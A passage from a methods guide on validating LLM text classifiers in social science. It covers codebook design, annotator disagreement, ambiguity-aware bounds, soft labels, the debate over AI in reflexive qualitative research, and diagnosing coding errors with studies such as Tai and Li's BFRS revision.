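Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed eight leading journals in political science, sociology, psychology and related fields. They collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 and found 27 in which researchers had prompted an LLM to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 separate measurement tasks, 47 of which involved labelling or scoring data. (The other three simulated survey respondents.)

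| What the researchers did | Tasks, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| **Named the concept without defining it** | 29 |
| **Gave the model a detailed definition with inclusion and exclusion rules** | 4 |
| **Compared the output with a reference standard** | 39 |
| **Used human data as that standard** | 30 |
| **Used another computational method as that standard** | 16 |
| **Reported no validation** | 8 |
| **Reported how they extracted the label from the model's answer** | 6 |

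(Some tasks used both kinds of standard, and a chart in the paper gives 38 comparisons instead of 39.)

The studies usually compared the classifier's output with a reference standard, but the quality of these comparisons varied. Most of these studies reported raw agreement or a correlation, neither of which corrects for chance. For six of the tasks with human data, they didn't report how well the coders agreed with each other. One study had human labels for only 50 of its 68,000 posts. When researchers used an off-the-shelf tool such as a word-counting program as the standard, they mostly hadn't checked that the tool worked on their task, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the classifier is valid. Only 14 of the 42 validated tasks had more than one kind of evidence for validity.

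The counts come from a small set of papers, one of which contributed ten tasks. Two coders split the papers and one reviewed the other's work, so the classifications depend a good deal on one person's judgement. But Desai and colleagues chose journals with high standards, so there is little reason to expect better practice elsewhere.

They want journals to require fuller reporting, and templates for this already exist. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers one for LLMs used as judges or labellers, with 45 questions on five cards. Several cover the steps of this audit: how the researcher built the test set and whether it includes hard cases, which models and prompts she tried, whether she reported the results of that tuning, when she decided to stop, and which model version she used and when. The cards set no pass mark, so a researcher could answer all 45 questions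 candidly and still have a classifier that misses half of the protests, but her readers could find that out.

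## Deciding what disagreement means when careful readers differ

In the political scientist's audit sample, the model and her coders gave different labels to 70 of the 1,000 reports. Recall and precision count all 70 as the model's mistakes. If she rereads them, she will find that the model was wrong about some and the coder was wrong about others, for instance by marking a march as a protest without noticing that the marchers set fire to cars. She will be unsure about still others. Suppose a newspaper writes that several hundred people gathered outside the ministry and that "windows broke during the evening". Her codebook excludes violent crowds from the "protest" label, but the report doesn't say who broke the windows. If the coder labels it "protest" and the model labels it "not protest", both labels may fit a careful reading, and neither breaks a rule in the codebook.

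### Fourteen studies, thirteen models and three coders

Nakamura and colleagues tried to measure how much disagreement is of this last kind. They took 14 political science studies, chose one category from each (such as negative campaigning, or moral rhetoric in party manifestos) and drew 100 texts at random per study. Thirteen LLMs, from Mistral-7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the texts. So did three political science doctoral students, who wrote the paper. Another 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study. Everyone working on a study used the same codebook.

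The students' own agreement varied enormously. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, which is no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the studies into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven below it:

| | Higher-agreement studies | Lower-agreement studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha among the students** | 0.61 | 0.28 |
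| **Alpha between a model and the students, all models except Mistral-7B** | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| **Models' agreement with one student when the other two agree** | 89% | 81% |
| **The same when the other two disagree** | 66% | 65% |
| **Disagreement among models when the students are unanimous** | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| **The same when the students are split** | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". It gives 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If two of 13 models differ from the rest, the value is about 0.25.

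Models and students thus tended to disagree about the same texts. In the lower-agreement studies, the models agreed with the students slightly more than the students agreed with each other, which doesn't have to mean the models read better. If three coders each depart at random from a common reading on 20 per cent of texts, any two of them agree on 68 per cent, while a model that always gives the common reading agrees with each of them on 80 per cent. In the higher-agreement studies, the weakest of the newer models reached 0.47, well short of the students' 0.61.

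Readers can disagree about a text because it supports two interpretations, or because it is hard, with one right answer that tired people and weak models both miss. These two cases look the same in the table. To help separate them, Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists with doctorates to label 20 texts from one of two studies, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on the first half and 60 per cent on the second. Coin tosses would agree 50 per cent of the time. Expertise therefore settled few of the contested cases, though this result rests on very few texts.

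For the other result, they rewrote the codebook for a study of what advisers told American presidents during Cold War crises, adding clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from the codebook, and clearer instructions could remove it. The students had written the new rules and had already labelled the same texts, so familiarity may explain part of their gain. It can't explain why alpha among crowd workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36, because different workers used each version. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions.

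The evidence from Nakamura and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that a researcher has little reason to prefer attentive human coders to a good LLM on quality alone. Their coders had no training, pilot round or discussion, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably understates what a trained team would achieve. The gap between trained and untrained coders can be wide, as it was between Hunter's trained coders and the outsiders who applied his codebook. The students also reconstructed the codebooks for the 14 studies from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models being tested.

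They checked this second weakness on three other studies with detailed codebooks. For nostalgic rhetoric, the students' alpha was 0.55 and the original coders' was 0.56, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with the original coders. On BFRS, the Pakistani violence data, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, while the students reached only 0.46. So the reconstructed codebooks don't explain the main result. The best models match or beat careful outsiders, but the models and the outsiders may still share a mistake that a specialist would catch.

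The political scientist can use disagreement between models to find the reports she needs to read. She can run several capable models over a batch, read the reports they label differently, and add a rule wherever the codebook doesn't cover the case. For example, she might decide that a gathering counts as peaceful unless the report attributes violence to its members, which would settle the case of the broken windows. She stops when new rules no longer reduce the disagreement.

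### Putting bounds on an ambiguous count

Some reports will remain ambiguous. A rule such as "code all unclear cases as not protest" would raise agreement, but only by hiding the problem. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving these texts without a label and calculating how much they could matter. Let A_i be 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 if not, and let Y_i be 1 if an unambiguous text belongs to the category. The share θ of texts in the category then lies between two values:

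(1/N) Σ (1 − A_i)Y_i ≤ θ ≤ (1/N) Σ [(1 − A_i)Y_i + A_i]

A researcher can report the share of texts in a category as a range, counting every ambiguous text as outside the category for the lower bound and inside it for the upper bound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are ambiguous and 150 of the other 900 describe protests. The share of protests is then between 15 per cent (150 reports) and 25 per cent (150 plus the 100 ambiguous ones). The distance between the bounds is always the share of ambiguous texts, here 10 points. A majority vote among coders would give a single figure between the bounds, with a margin of error that would not reflect the ambiguity.

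This calculation requires researchers to judge which texts are ambiguous and to have correct labels on the rest, though an extension in the paper's appendix relaxes the labelling requirement. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever in doubt, because missing an ambiguous text can make the bounds too narrow, while marking a text unnecessarily only widens them.

Nobody can judge by hand whether each report in a whole archive is ambiguous, so researchers use disagreement among models as a proxy and correct the result with a random sample. Suppose the models split on 1,500 of 10,000 reports, or 15 per cent. The political scientist reads 500 reports drawn at random. The models split on 75 of these, but she finds only 45 of the 75 ambiguous, along with 10 on which the models agreed. The sample therefore contains 55 ambiguous reports, 20 fewer than the models' disagreement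 suggested. Those 20 are 4 per cent of the sample, so she lowers her estimate for the archive from 15 to 11 per cent.

The same idea works for a regression, because each text labeled 1 adds a known weight to the coefficient. To find the upper bound, the researcher labels each ambiguous text 1 if its weight is positive and 0 if its weight is negative, and reverses these labels for the lower bound. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a study of which states present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous. For instance, some speakers called climate change a threat to human survival but did not suggest that it was a matter for the Security Council, and the study's definition mentions both. Two standard methods that give every passage one label produced precise estimates, but the bounds showed that some choice of defensible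 labels could reverse the sign of a coefficient.

That bound is a worst case and probably too pessimistic. To reach it, a reader would have to count talk of human survival as security language when one country uses it but not when another does. A reader who applied either interpretation consistently would get a result within the bound. The political scientist could therefore also run her regression once under each consistent interpretation, to see how much her result depends on a choice that somebody might actually make.

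### One rule or many opinions

So far, the researcher has tried to remove disagreement or allow for it, because she wants every coder to apply her definition. Another researcher might want to know what the public regards as a protest, and for that study the disagreement is the finding. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach *prescriptive* annotation, where coders apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, and the second *descriptive* annotation, where coders give their own.

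Röttger and colleagues showed the difference with 60 people and 200 Twitter posts, dividing the people at random into three groups of 20:

| | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked whether they personally found the post hateful** | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| **Asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines** | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| **Asked the same, with only a short definition** | 72.5% | 0.15 |

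Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two coders. Coders given the short definition agreed with each other no more than coders giving their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. A researcher who writes a one-sentence definition may therefore think her coders are applying a rule when they are in effect giving their own opinions. Many researchers who use LLMs may be making this mistake, since Desai and colleagues found that detailed definitions are rare.

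The choice between prescriptive and descriptive annotation determines how to interpret a low kappa. In prescriptive work, a low kappa means that coders misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps, and the researcher should fix whichever it is. In descriptive work, it measures at most how subjective the question is. It doesn't measure the quality of the labels, and the researcher can't easily distinguish a sincere minority opinion from a careless click.

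Descriptive work also needs far more annotators, chosen to represent some population. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts. The choice of annotators affects the results, since earlier studies found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The political scientist can have her three coders apply a rule, but she can't use them to measure public opinion.

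A label alone doesn't show why a coder chose it, so *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that prescriptive coders record which guideline they applied to each text. If two coders disagree about the broken windows, and one cites the rule on violence while the other cites the rule on police attacks, the researcher knows that her codebook needs to specify which rule takes priority.

### Keeping more than one answer

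Researchers in language technology use the term *human label variation* for differences between annotators that are not simply errors. One way to preserve these differences is to store the whole distribution of labels. If 60 of 100 readers call a report a protest, its label becomes 0.6. A majority vote would record "protest", the same label it would give a report that all 100 readers called a protest.

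A classifier can learn from such *soft labels* with a small change to the loss in the first section. For this report, the loss is

−[0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability of "protest". It is smallest at p = 0.6. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training rewards the model for certainty that the readers didn't have.

Soft labels suit a descriptive study but are less helpful to the political scientist, because adding them up would weight each reading by the number of coders who held it. Nakamura and colleagues object to averaging over defensible readings because it defines a new quantity and leaves the original one unknown.

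Collecting one answer per reader also loses information about the readers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study *rating indeterminacy*, where a text has more than one correct rating. They compare *forced choice*, where a rater must pick one option, with a *response set*, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

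Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Thirty think that only "toxic" is reasonable, 20 think that only "not toxic" is, and 50 would accept either. If nine in ten of those 50 pick "toxic" when forced to choose, the share of "toxic" ratings is

0.30 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.75

If only one in ten of the raters who accept both answers chooses the label, its share is 0.35 and it loses its majority, even though no one's view of the comment has changed. The raters' habit in doubtful cases, such as playing safe, decides the reference label. A model that treats both answers as acceptable but defaults to the other one will be scored as wrong.

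Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences with five commercial LLMs that rated the toxicity of another model's output. Selecting a model by its agreement with forced-choice labels, the usual procedure, led to one that performed 34 per cent worse than the model chosen by their own method. The result comes from a single dataset, and toxicity is notoriously subjective. Their analysis also assumes that all raters respond to doubt in the same way, which real raters surely don't.

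However, the researcher can easily fix this by letting coders tick both labels, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The political scientist should do this in her audit sample, since every report with two ticks may belong in the ambiguous group in her bounds.

### The view that there is no label to recover

All of these methods treat ambiguous text as an exception, or at least as one kind of text among others. Many qualitative researchers hold the stronger position that all text is open to interpretation. In *reflexive thematic analysis*, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed for interviews and similar material, the researcher builds themes through close reading and examines how her own background and assumptions shape them. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive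 thematic analysis*, describe themes as products of the analysis that nobody could know beforehand, and they regard the researcher's subjectivity as a resource. In an earlier editorial, which Glessmer (2026) quotes in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, they "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate", because meaning is not fixed within data.

In the editorial's example, "good experiences in healthcare" is a topic, which a researcher could write into a codebook before reading a single interview. "Validation of my personhood" is a theme in the editorial's sense, an interpretation somebody had to reach about what those experiences had in common.

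*When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of patients and health workers in Jordan, shows how such researchers handle disagreement. One researcher led the coding, and a second read six early transcripts to offer other readings that might challenge the first researcher's assumptions, rather than to verify the codes or reach consensus. They chose not to calculate a reliability statistic.

If meaning arises between a text and a situated reader, Nakamura and colleagues concede too little, because even the texts on which everyone agrees have no built-in label. The agreement shows that the readers share assumptions. Three doctoral students from one university, and models trained on much the same text, might share many of them.

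In late 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries applied this position to AI. In their letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), they argue that generative AI does not fit reflexive analysis because the method requires a subjective, positioned researcher. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, and they reject the use of AI in every phase, including initial coding.

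### Replies to the letter

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, answers the letter with an experiment. In a separate study, a team led by Jowsey, the letter's first author, had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a complete thematic analysis of whole datasets in one prompt. For interviews about parenting and mental health, Copilot invented seven of the eight quotations it returned. De Paoli gave the same interviews to GPT-4o in smaller portions and separate steps. He checked 21 of the resulting 273 quotations and found all of them in the transcripts, four in shortened form. He also compared the titles of the themes with those in the original published study and judged that many of the themes were similar.

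This refutes the claim that an LLM can't produce a usable list of themes, but it doesn't answer the letter's main argument. De Paoli asks whether the output is close enough to a human analyst's, and someone who thinks two good analysts should differ won't accept closeness as the test.

Other replies defend AI as an aid to a human interpreter. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis and sees no case for banning both. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI covers many models, some of which scholars can configure, and that these can support an analyst without replacing her judgement.

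Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, gives an example from a study of classroom discussions. The AI counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed it, and the mismatch made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the example is plausible, and the analysts used the model much as the Jordanian study used its second reader.

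Some defenders of AI reject agreement scores as firmly as opponents of AI do. In the article that Glessmer discusses, Nguyen-Trung and Friese want researchers to question an LLM about their material as they might question a colleague. They call it a mistake to use inter-rater reliability to "prove" that the AI works, because the statistic belongs to a different idea of research.

### Which audit methods would lose their footing

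If the reflexive position is right about a given study, most of the audit so far has nothing to stand on:

| Method | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy, precision, recall and F1** | They fail, because each needs a correct label |
| **Correcting an estimate with expert labels** | It fails for the same reason |
| **Kappa, alpha and the alternative annotator test** | They still describe how alike the readers are, but a high score is no sign of quality |
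| **Ambiguity-aware bounds** | Every text is ambiguous, so the bounds run from 0 to 100 per cent |
| **Minimal pairs and swapped labels** | They still test whether a model follows instructions, but a reflexive analyst has no fixed codebook for it to follow |
| **Repeated runs and reworded prompts** | They still show how stable the tool is |
| **Checking quotations against the source** | Nothing changes, since an invented quotation is wrong on any view |

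Whether this applies to the political scientist depends on what she claims. Braun and Clarke describe other families of thematic analysis besides the reflexive one, including one built around reliable coding, and ask that the parts of a study fit together. They don't say that all research on texts must be reflexive. The political scientist has published her own definition and wants to count the reports that meet it. With detailed guidelines, 20 strangers reached an average agreement of 94 per cent on whether posts were hateful, so people can apply a shared rule to difficult material. A reflexive researcher could reply that the guidelines merely replaced twenty readings with the reading of whoever wrote them, but the political scientist wants a single reading because she is counting reports under a stated definition.

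Her position would be weaker if she studied moral appeals. Nakamura and his co-authors disagreed about one manifesto sentence that compares a country's health system to a high-wire act from which families might fall. It could be an appeal to care for the vulnerable, or an ordinary complaint about policy that uses a colourful image. She could write a rule that settles the label, and her coders and model might follow it perfectly, but she could no longer say that the label records what the party meant or what its voters heard.

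## Tracing coding errors to their source

Suppose the political scientist sets aside the ambiguous reports among her 70 disagreements. For the rest, she wants to know whether the model, the coder or the codebook caused the error, because each needs a different fix. She can't tell from her scores, so she has to read the reports.

### Reading the model's answers

For *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers from each of their three datasets, next to the texts, the human labels and the codebook. They worked out their categories on about 50 errors from the Manifesto data and then sorted every sampled answer into one of six. The table gives the shares in per cent, which don't all add up to 100 because of rounding:

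| | BFRS (24 answers) | CCC (50) | Manifesto (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model correct** | 38 | 48 | 11 |
| **Human label wrong** | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| **Text damaged or missing context** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Several labels, or an invented one** | 0 | 2 | 45 |
| **Valid label, but wrong meaning or reasoning** | 50 | 26 | 29 |
| **Other, such as an ambiguous codebook** | 4 | 10 | 2 |

On CCC, Halterman and Keith blamed the model for 14 of the 50 answers and found some other problem in 11. These shares are weak evidence about current models, but the causes of coding errors are more varied than a single score can show.

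One CCC article opened by describing a "rally" outside a statehouse, where about three dozen people called for Donald Trump's removal from office. The model labelled it RALLY, although Halterman and Keith think it clearly fits the codebook's definition of DEMONSTRATION. They suspect it did so because the word "rally" appears in the first sentence. Such word matching can also produce correct labels, as when the model labelled a sentence in favour of "peaceful negotiations" PEACE.

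One article can't show how common this error is. The precision and recall that Halterman and Keith report for each label imply that the model used DEMONSTRATION for roughly 150 of 1,009 articles, while the human coders used it for 17. The model used RALLY for about 155 articles, compared with the coders' 232. Matching words may explain some of the errors, but the larger problem was that the model used DEMONSTRATION far too often. To test whether the model matched words in a single article, a researcher can replace "rally" with "gathering" and see whether the label changes.

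In the Manifesto sample, the model ignored an exclusion when it coded a party's promise of more financial support for university students from poor families. It answered WELFARE_POSITIVE "or EDUCATION_POSITIVE", although the codebook's welfare entry excludes education. Halterman and Keith counted this as an answer with several labels, but their program records the first valid label it finds, so the dataset would contain only WELFARE_POSITIVE. In another case, the model answered COUNTER_PROTEST and the program recorded PROTEST. The political scientist should therefore look at the raw answers before she blames the model or the codebook.

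Sometimes the model's label and the human label are both wrong. In a BFRS report, an army post came under heavy gunfire after a Taliban deadline expired, and the soldiers fired back. The model's label was ATTACK_ON_STATE, which the codebook reserves for the armed forces of other countries. The human label was GUERILLA_ATTACK_ON_GOV_FORCES, and Halterman and Keith counted the case as the model's mistake. But the codebook also classifies gun battles between soldiers and militants as conventional attacks, so the human label looks wrong too.

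### Labels used too often or too rarely

Precision and recall have the same numerator, so their ratio shows whether a model overuses a label:

model's total / coders' total = recall / precision

For the political scientist's model, this ratio is 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.70, so the model applies the label "protest" about 70 times for every 100 times the coders do. A ratio below 1 suggests that the model's threshold for applying the label is too strict, and a ratio above 1 suggests that it is too loose.

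Changing the prompt can move the ratio from one side of 1 to the other. The best-documented case is "authority", one of the foundations in moral foundations theory, which holds that people base moral judgements on a few basic concerns such as care and loyalty. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation for 16,123 Reddit comments. Accuracy was high, between 0.90 and 0.98 for each foundation, mainly because most comments contained none of them. But Pita reports from the study's detailed results that GPT-4 found only about 15 of every 100 comments that human coders had marked as authority.

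In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 all the foundations at once and asked which applied. According to Pita, the model used "authority" far too often, and only 13 to 19 per cent of those labels were right. Differences between the two studies' texts may explain part of the reversal.

A third study avoids this problem by using the same 2,983 social media posts throughout. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's labels with those of trained annotators. With instructions alone, ChatGPT's odds of calling a post moral were about 13 times the annotators'. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its odds of calling a post *non-moral* were nearly twice theirs. Pita reports that ChatGPT went from applying the authority label 96 per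 cent more often than the annotators to applying it 38 per cent less often. The average F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.32, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would have seen an improvement and missed the reversal.

Pita concludes that a model whose errors change direction with the prompt's wording is not measuring the concept. A milder explanation is that the wording changes how much evidence the model needs to apply the label, but the model still ranks the posts in the same order. A researcher can check this by comparing the posts labeled under each prompt. If nearly every post labeled under the strict prompt is also labeled under the lenient one, the prompts differ mainly in their threshold. If the two sets barely overlap, Pita's conclusion is probably right. The labels for authority were poor either way, since the best model in Bulla's study reached an F1 of only 0.25, compared with 0.67 for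 the best human annotator.

Newer models seem to miss fewer cases. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 texts and found that the models missed far fewer cases than human annotators did. But a model that answers "yes" more readily will also miss fewer cases, so this result has to be read together with the false-alarm rate.

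Two models can also err in opposite directions on the same kind of task. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compares three small open models on six sets of tweets, each with four prompts. Zephyr underused labels for harmful content, missing 72.9 per cent of offensive tweets and wrongly flagging only 3.1 per cent of the others. If 30 per cent of tweets were offensive, it would report about 10 per cent. Mistral and Qwen2.5 overused such labels, and Mistral flagged 60.4 per cent of the tweets that weren't hate speech. If 10 per cent of tweets were hateful, these false alarms alone would bring Mistral's estimate to 54 per cent.

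On abortion, all three models labeled too many tweets neutral and underestimated the share opposed by 24 to 40 percentage points. No prompt in the study corrected every model's errors, and one that stressed safety could make the abortion estimates worse. Switching models to remove a bias may therefore leave it in place or introduce the opposite bias.

### Finding the weak categories

Tai and Li have turned this kind of reading into a fixed procedure that uses the scores to select the few texts a researcher has to read. They applied it to BFRS and to Hunter's codebook on how leaders claim credit and shift blame, using Llama-3.3-70B to label the texts. They did all the diagnosis on a development sample and used a held-out sample to score the codebook before and after revision.

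The procedure begins by calculating precision, recall and F1 for each category. It nominates the category with the lowest F1, provided that it is clearly lower than the next one. It also nominates the category with the largest gap between precision and recall, provided that the gap is clearly different from zero. ("Clearly" means that a 95 per cent interval, computed by resampling the texts many times, lies entirely on one side of zero.)

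On 573 development reports from BFRS, the category "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.40, and the next lowest was 0.60. Government attacks on civilians had the largest gap between precision (0.85) and recall (0.46). Five other categories, including "Riot", had clear gaps, but the rule selects only the largest. This limits the work but may leave some faults unexamined.

The next step is to use a confusion matrix to find where the errors go. "Other" is a *residual category*, meant for events that fit nowhere else. The coders placed 50 reports there. The model put 21 of these in "Other", 15 in "Assassination", 6 in "Terrorism" and 8 elsewhere. It also labeled as "Other" about 33 reports that belonged to different categories, including 13 riots and 9 assassinations. It therefore used the label about 54 times, close to the coders' 50, so comparing only the totals would have hidden these errors.

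The sample also overstates the model's precision for "Other". Tai and Li drew roughly equal numbers from each category, but in the full data assassinations are about five times as common as "Other". If the model makes the same errors at the same rates there, its precision for "Other" falls from 0.39 to below 0.25, because many more assassinations are misclassified as "Other". The researcher has to reweight results from any stratified sample before she applies them to her archive.

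In Hunter's data, the residual category was "Descriptive", for statements that assign neither credit nor blame. The model overused it, correctly labeling 41 of the 50 descriptive statements but also applying the label to 29 others. Judging by the recall figures, most of those 29 claimed or shared credit.

To check how many labelled texts these steps need, Tai and Li repeated the steps 200 times with only 20 texts per category. "Other" came out lowest in 96 per cent of the repetitions. Both problems were large, though, and subtler ones would need more texts.

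### Four verdicts

For each pattern of errors, the researcher now reads five texts, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear. She compares each text with the codebook, the human label and the model's label. If the model has given reasons, she treats them as a hint only, since they may not reflect how it arrived at the label. She then reaches one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Remedy |
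|---|---|---|
| **Model error** | The codebook clearly supports the human label | Leave the codebook alone; try another prompt or model, retrieval or fine-tuning |
| **Reference-label issue** | The codebook clearly supports the model's label, or coders labelled similar texts differently | Record the problem and recheck the labels; don't rewrite the codebook to match them |
| **Codebook defect** | The entries are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and the existing concept shows how to repair them | Revise the entry |
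| **New substantive decision** | The existing concept doesn't settle the case | Ask a specialist in the subject to decide and give reasons |

The political scientist's codebook requires a protest to have at least 50 people. If the model labels a gathering of twelve "protest", the model is wrong. If the coder gave it that label and the model didn't, the reference label is wrong. If she had never considered whether people have to gather in person, she would need to decide whether an online protest with thousands of participants counts.

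Tai and Li revise an entry only if the same fault in the same clause recurs in a majority of the texts they read. Five texts are a small sample for this rule. A clause that causes 30 per cent of the errors in a pattern will still be at fault in three or more of five randomly chosen texts about 16 per cent of the time. With ten texts, it will be at fault in six or more about 5 per cent of the time. Reading all ten takes little effort, and a second person should judge them independently.

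They found two defects in the BFRS codebook. The entry for "Other" defined the category mainly by what it was not, which gave the model little reason to choose it. The entry for "Assassination" contradicted itself. Its definition requires an attempt to kill a specific person, but a later sentence applies the label whenever somebody finds a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. The model had followed the later sentence and labelled unexplained deaths as assassinations.

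Tai and Li reached a different conclusion about the errors on government attacks. Of 50 reports that the coders had labelled as attacks on civilians, the model labelled 12 as attacks on armed groups, a neighbouring category. When Tai and Li read examples, they found that the coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying militants' houses or hideouts. They treated this as a problem with the reference labels and left both entries unchanged.

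The six printed reports follow a pattern, however. The three labelled as attacks on armed groups all mention helicopters or jets, and the three labelled as attacks on civilians mention no aircraft. The coders may have treated air strikes as combat and the demolition of houses as punishment. If so, their labels are consistent but lack a written rule. Six selected examples can't settle this, but they show that a convention among coders can easily look like carelessness to an outsider.

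A second model can help identify the source of an error. Tai and Li gave the same task to Gemma-4-31B, which mislabelled 9 of the 50 "Other" reports as assassinations. All 9 were among the 15 that Llama had mislabelled in the same way. An error that both models make on a text is more likely to come from the codebook or the human labels than an error that only one makes, though two models can also share a misreading.

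Misjudging the source of a coding error can lead a researcher to choose a fix that hides it. Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral had a higher weighted F1 on these 573 reports than Llama with the revised codebook, 0.78 against 0.75. But it found only 16 per cent of the "Other" reports, while Llama found 62 per cent. A researcher who blamed the model and fine-tuned it would have seen her overall score rise while missing most of the "Other" reports.

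### Revising the codebook and testing it on new texts

The new "Other" entry covers reports with too little information about the attacker and the target, and events that fit no other category, such as an injury from an old shell. Tai and Li then changed the sentence about bodies so that it applies only when the report shows that somebody singled out the victim. They made the changes one at a time to see the effect of each.

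On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.487 with the first change and to 0.535 with both. The 95 per cent interval for the total gain is 0.03 to 0.19. F1 for "Riot" rose from 0.725 to 0.771, although its entry had not changed, because fewer riots were classified as "Other". The average over all twelve categories barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, partly because recall for attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26. With the revision, Gemma's F1 also rose, from 0.456 to 0.509 on "Other" and from 0.760 to 0.840 on "Riot".

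There is good evidence that the wording itself caused the improvement. When Tai and Li replaced the category names with codes, so that the model had to rely on the entries, F1 for "Other" on the development reports still rose, from 0.24 to 0.42, slightly more than it had with the names in place.

In Hunter's codebook, the defect was the conflict described earlier over statements that Europe "must" do something. The revised entry makes such a statement descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. This rule came from Llama's errors. Gemma had a different problem: when a leader credited both their own government and the EU, it tended to treat the statement as claiming credit alone. Tai and Li therefore wrote another rule, under which joint credit counts as sharing, and tried both rules on both models. The table gives the average F1 over the four categories on 321 held-out statements:

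| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Original codebook** | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| **With the rule on "must" and "should"** | 0.679 | 0.654 |
| **With the rule on joint credit as well** | 0.644 | 0.672 |

The first rule improved Llama's labels but not Gemma's. The second helped Gemma but left Llama slightly below its starting score, because Llama applied the new wording too broadly and labeled statements as sharing credit when they did not. On the development statements, however, the second rule had raised Llama's average from 0.733 to 0.756, so without testing on new texts, a researcher using Llama would have adopted a rule that made its labels worse.

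These differences are small, and the size of the held-out sample decides whether a researcher can detect them. Tai and Li give a rule of thumb. Suppose a revision corrects d of the n held-out texts in a category and spoils none. Recall then rises by d/n, with a standard error of about √d/n, so the gain is √d standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, which makes d about 8. If a fault affects a share p of the category's texts, the researcher needs

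n ≈ 8 / p

If an unclear rule makes the model miss a tenth of protests, the political scientist needs about 80 protests in her held-out sample. Since a tenth of her reports describe protests, she has to label about 800 randomly chosen reports. In practice, revising the rule usually also makes a few correct labels wrong, so she should plan for a larger sample.

### Whether a higher score means a better codebook

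Tai and Li say that a higher F1 on held-out texts shows only that the new wording helps this model reproduce the human labels, not that the revision is right about the concept or that the labels have become more valid. If the political scientist's coders had counted riots as protests, deleting "peaceful" from her codebook would raise the F1 but lead the model to count riots she meant to exclude.

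The BFRS revision seems to have introduced a new contradiction. In the codebook that Halterman and Keith compiled, the example for "Other" is a man who shoots at his wife and kills his brother because he believes they are having an affair. Tai and Li kept the examples, but their new wording counts a person killed "for a stated personal, family, or political reason" as the victim of an assassination. The brother's death is therefore an "Assassination" under the new rule, although the example still labels it "Other". The F1 scores of both categories rose despite this contradiction.

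A stronger test is to have people apply the original and the revised codebook independently, as Nakamura and colleagues did with crowd workers for their Cold War codebook. The political scientist could do the same with two small groups of new coders. She should also read the texts whose labels changed, since only she can say whether the new labels are closer to what she means by a protest.

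## Checking whether the errors change the findings

Even with a better codebook, the political scientist's model will mislabel some reports. Whether this matters for her study depends on which reports it mislabels, and she can't learn that from accuracy, F1 or kappa.

### How one table can hide a false result

Suppose the 1,000 reports in the first section's confusion matrix come from two regions, with 500 reports and 50 protests in each. The model makes the same 70 errors as before, but most of its misses are in the south:

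| | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
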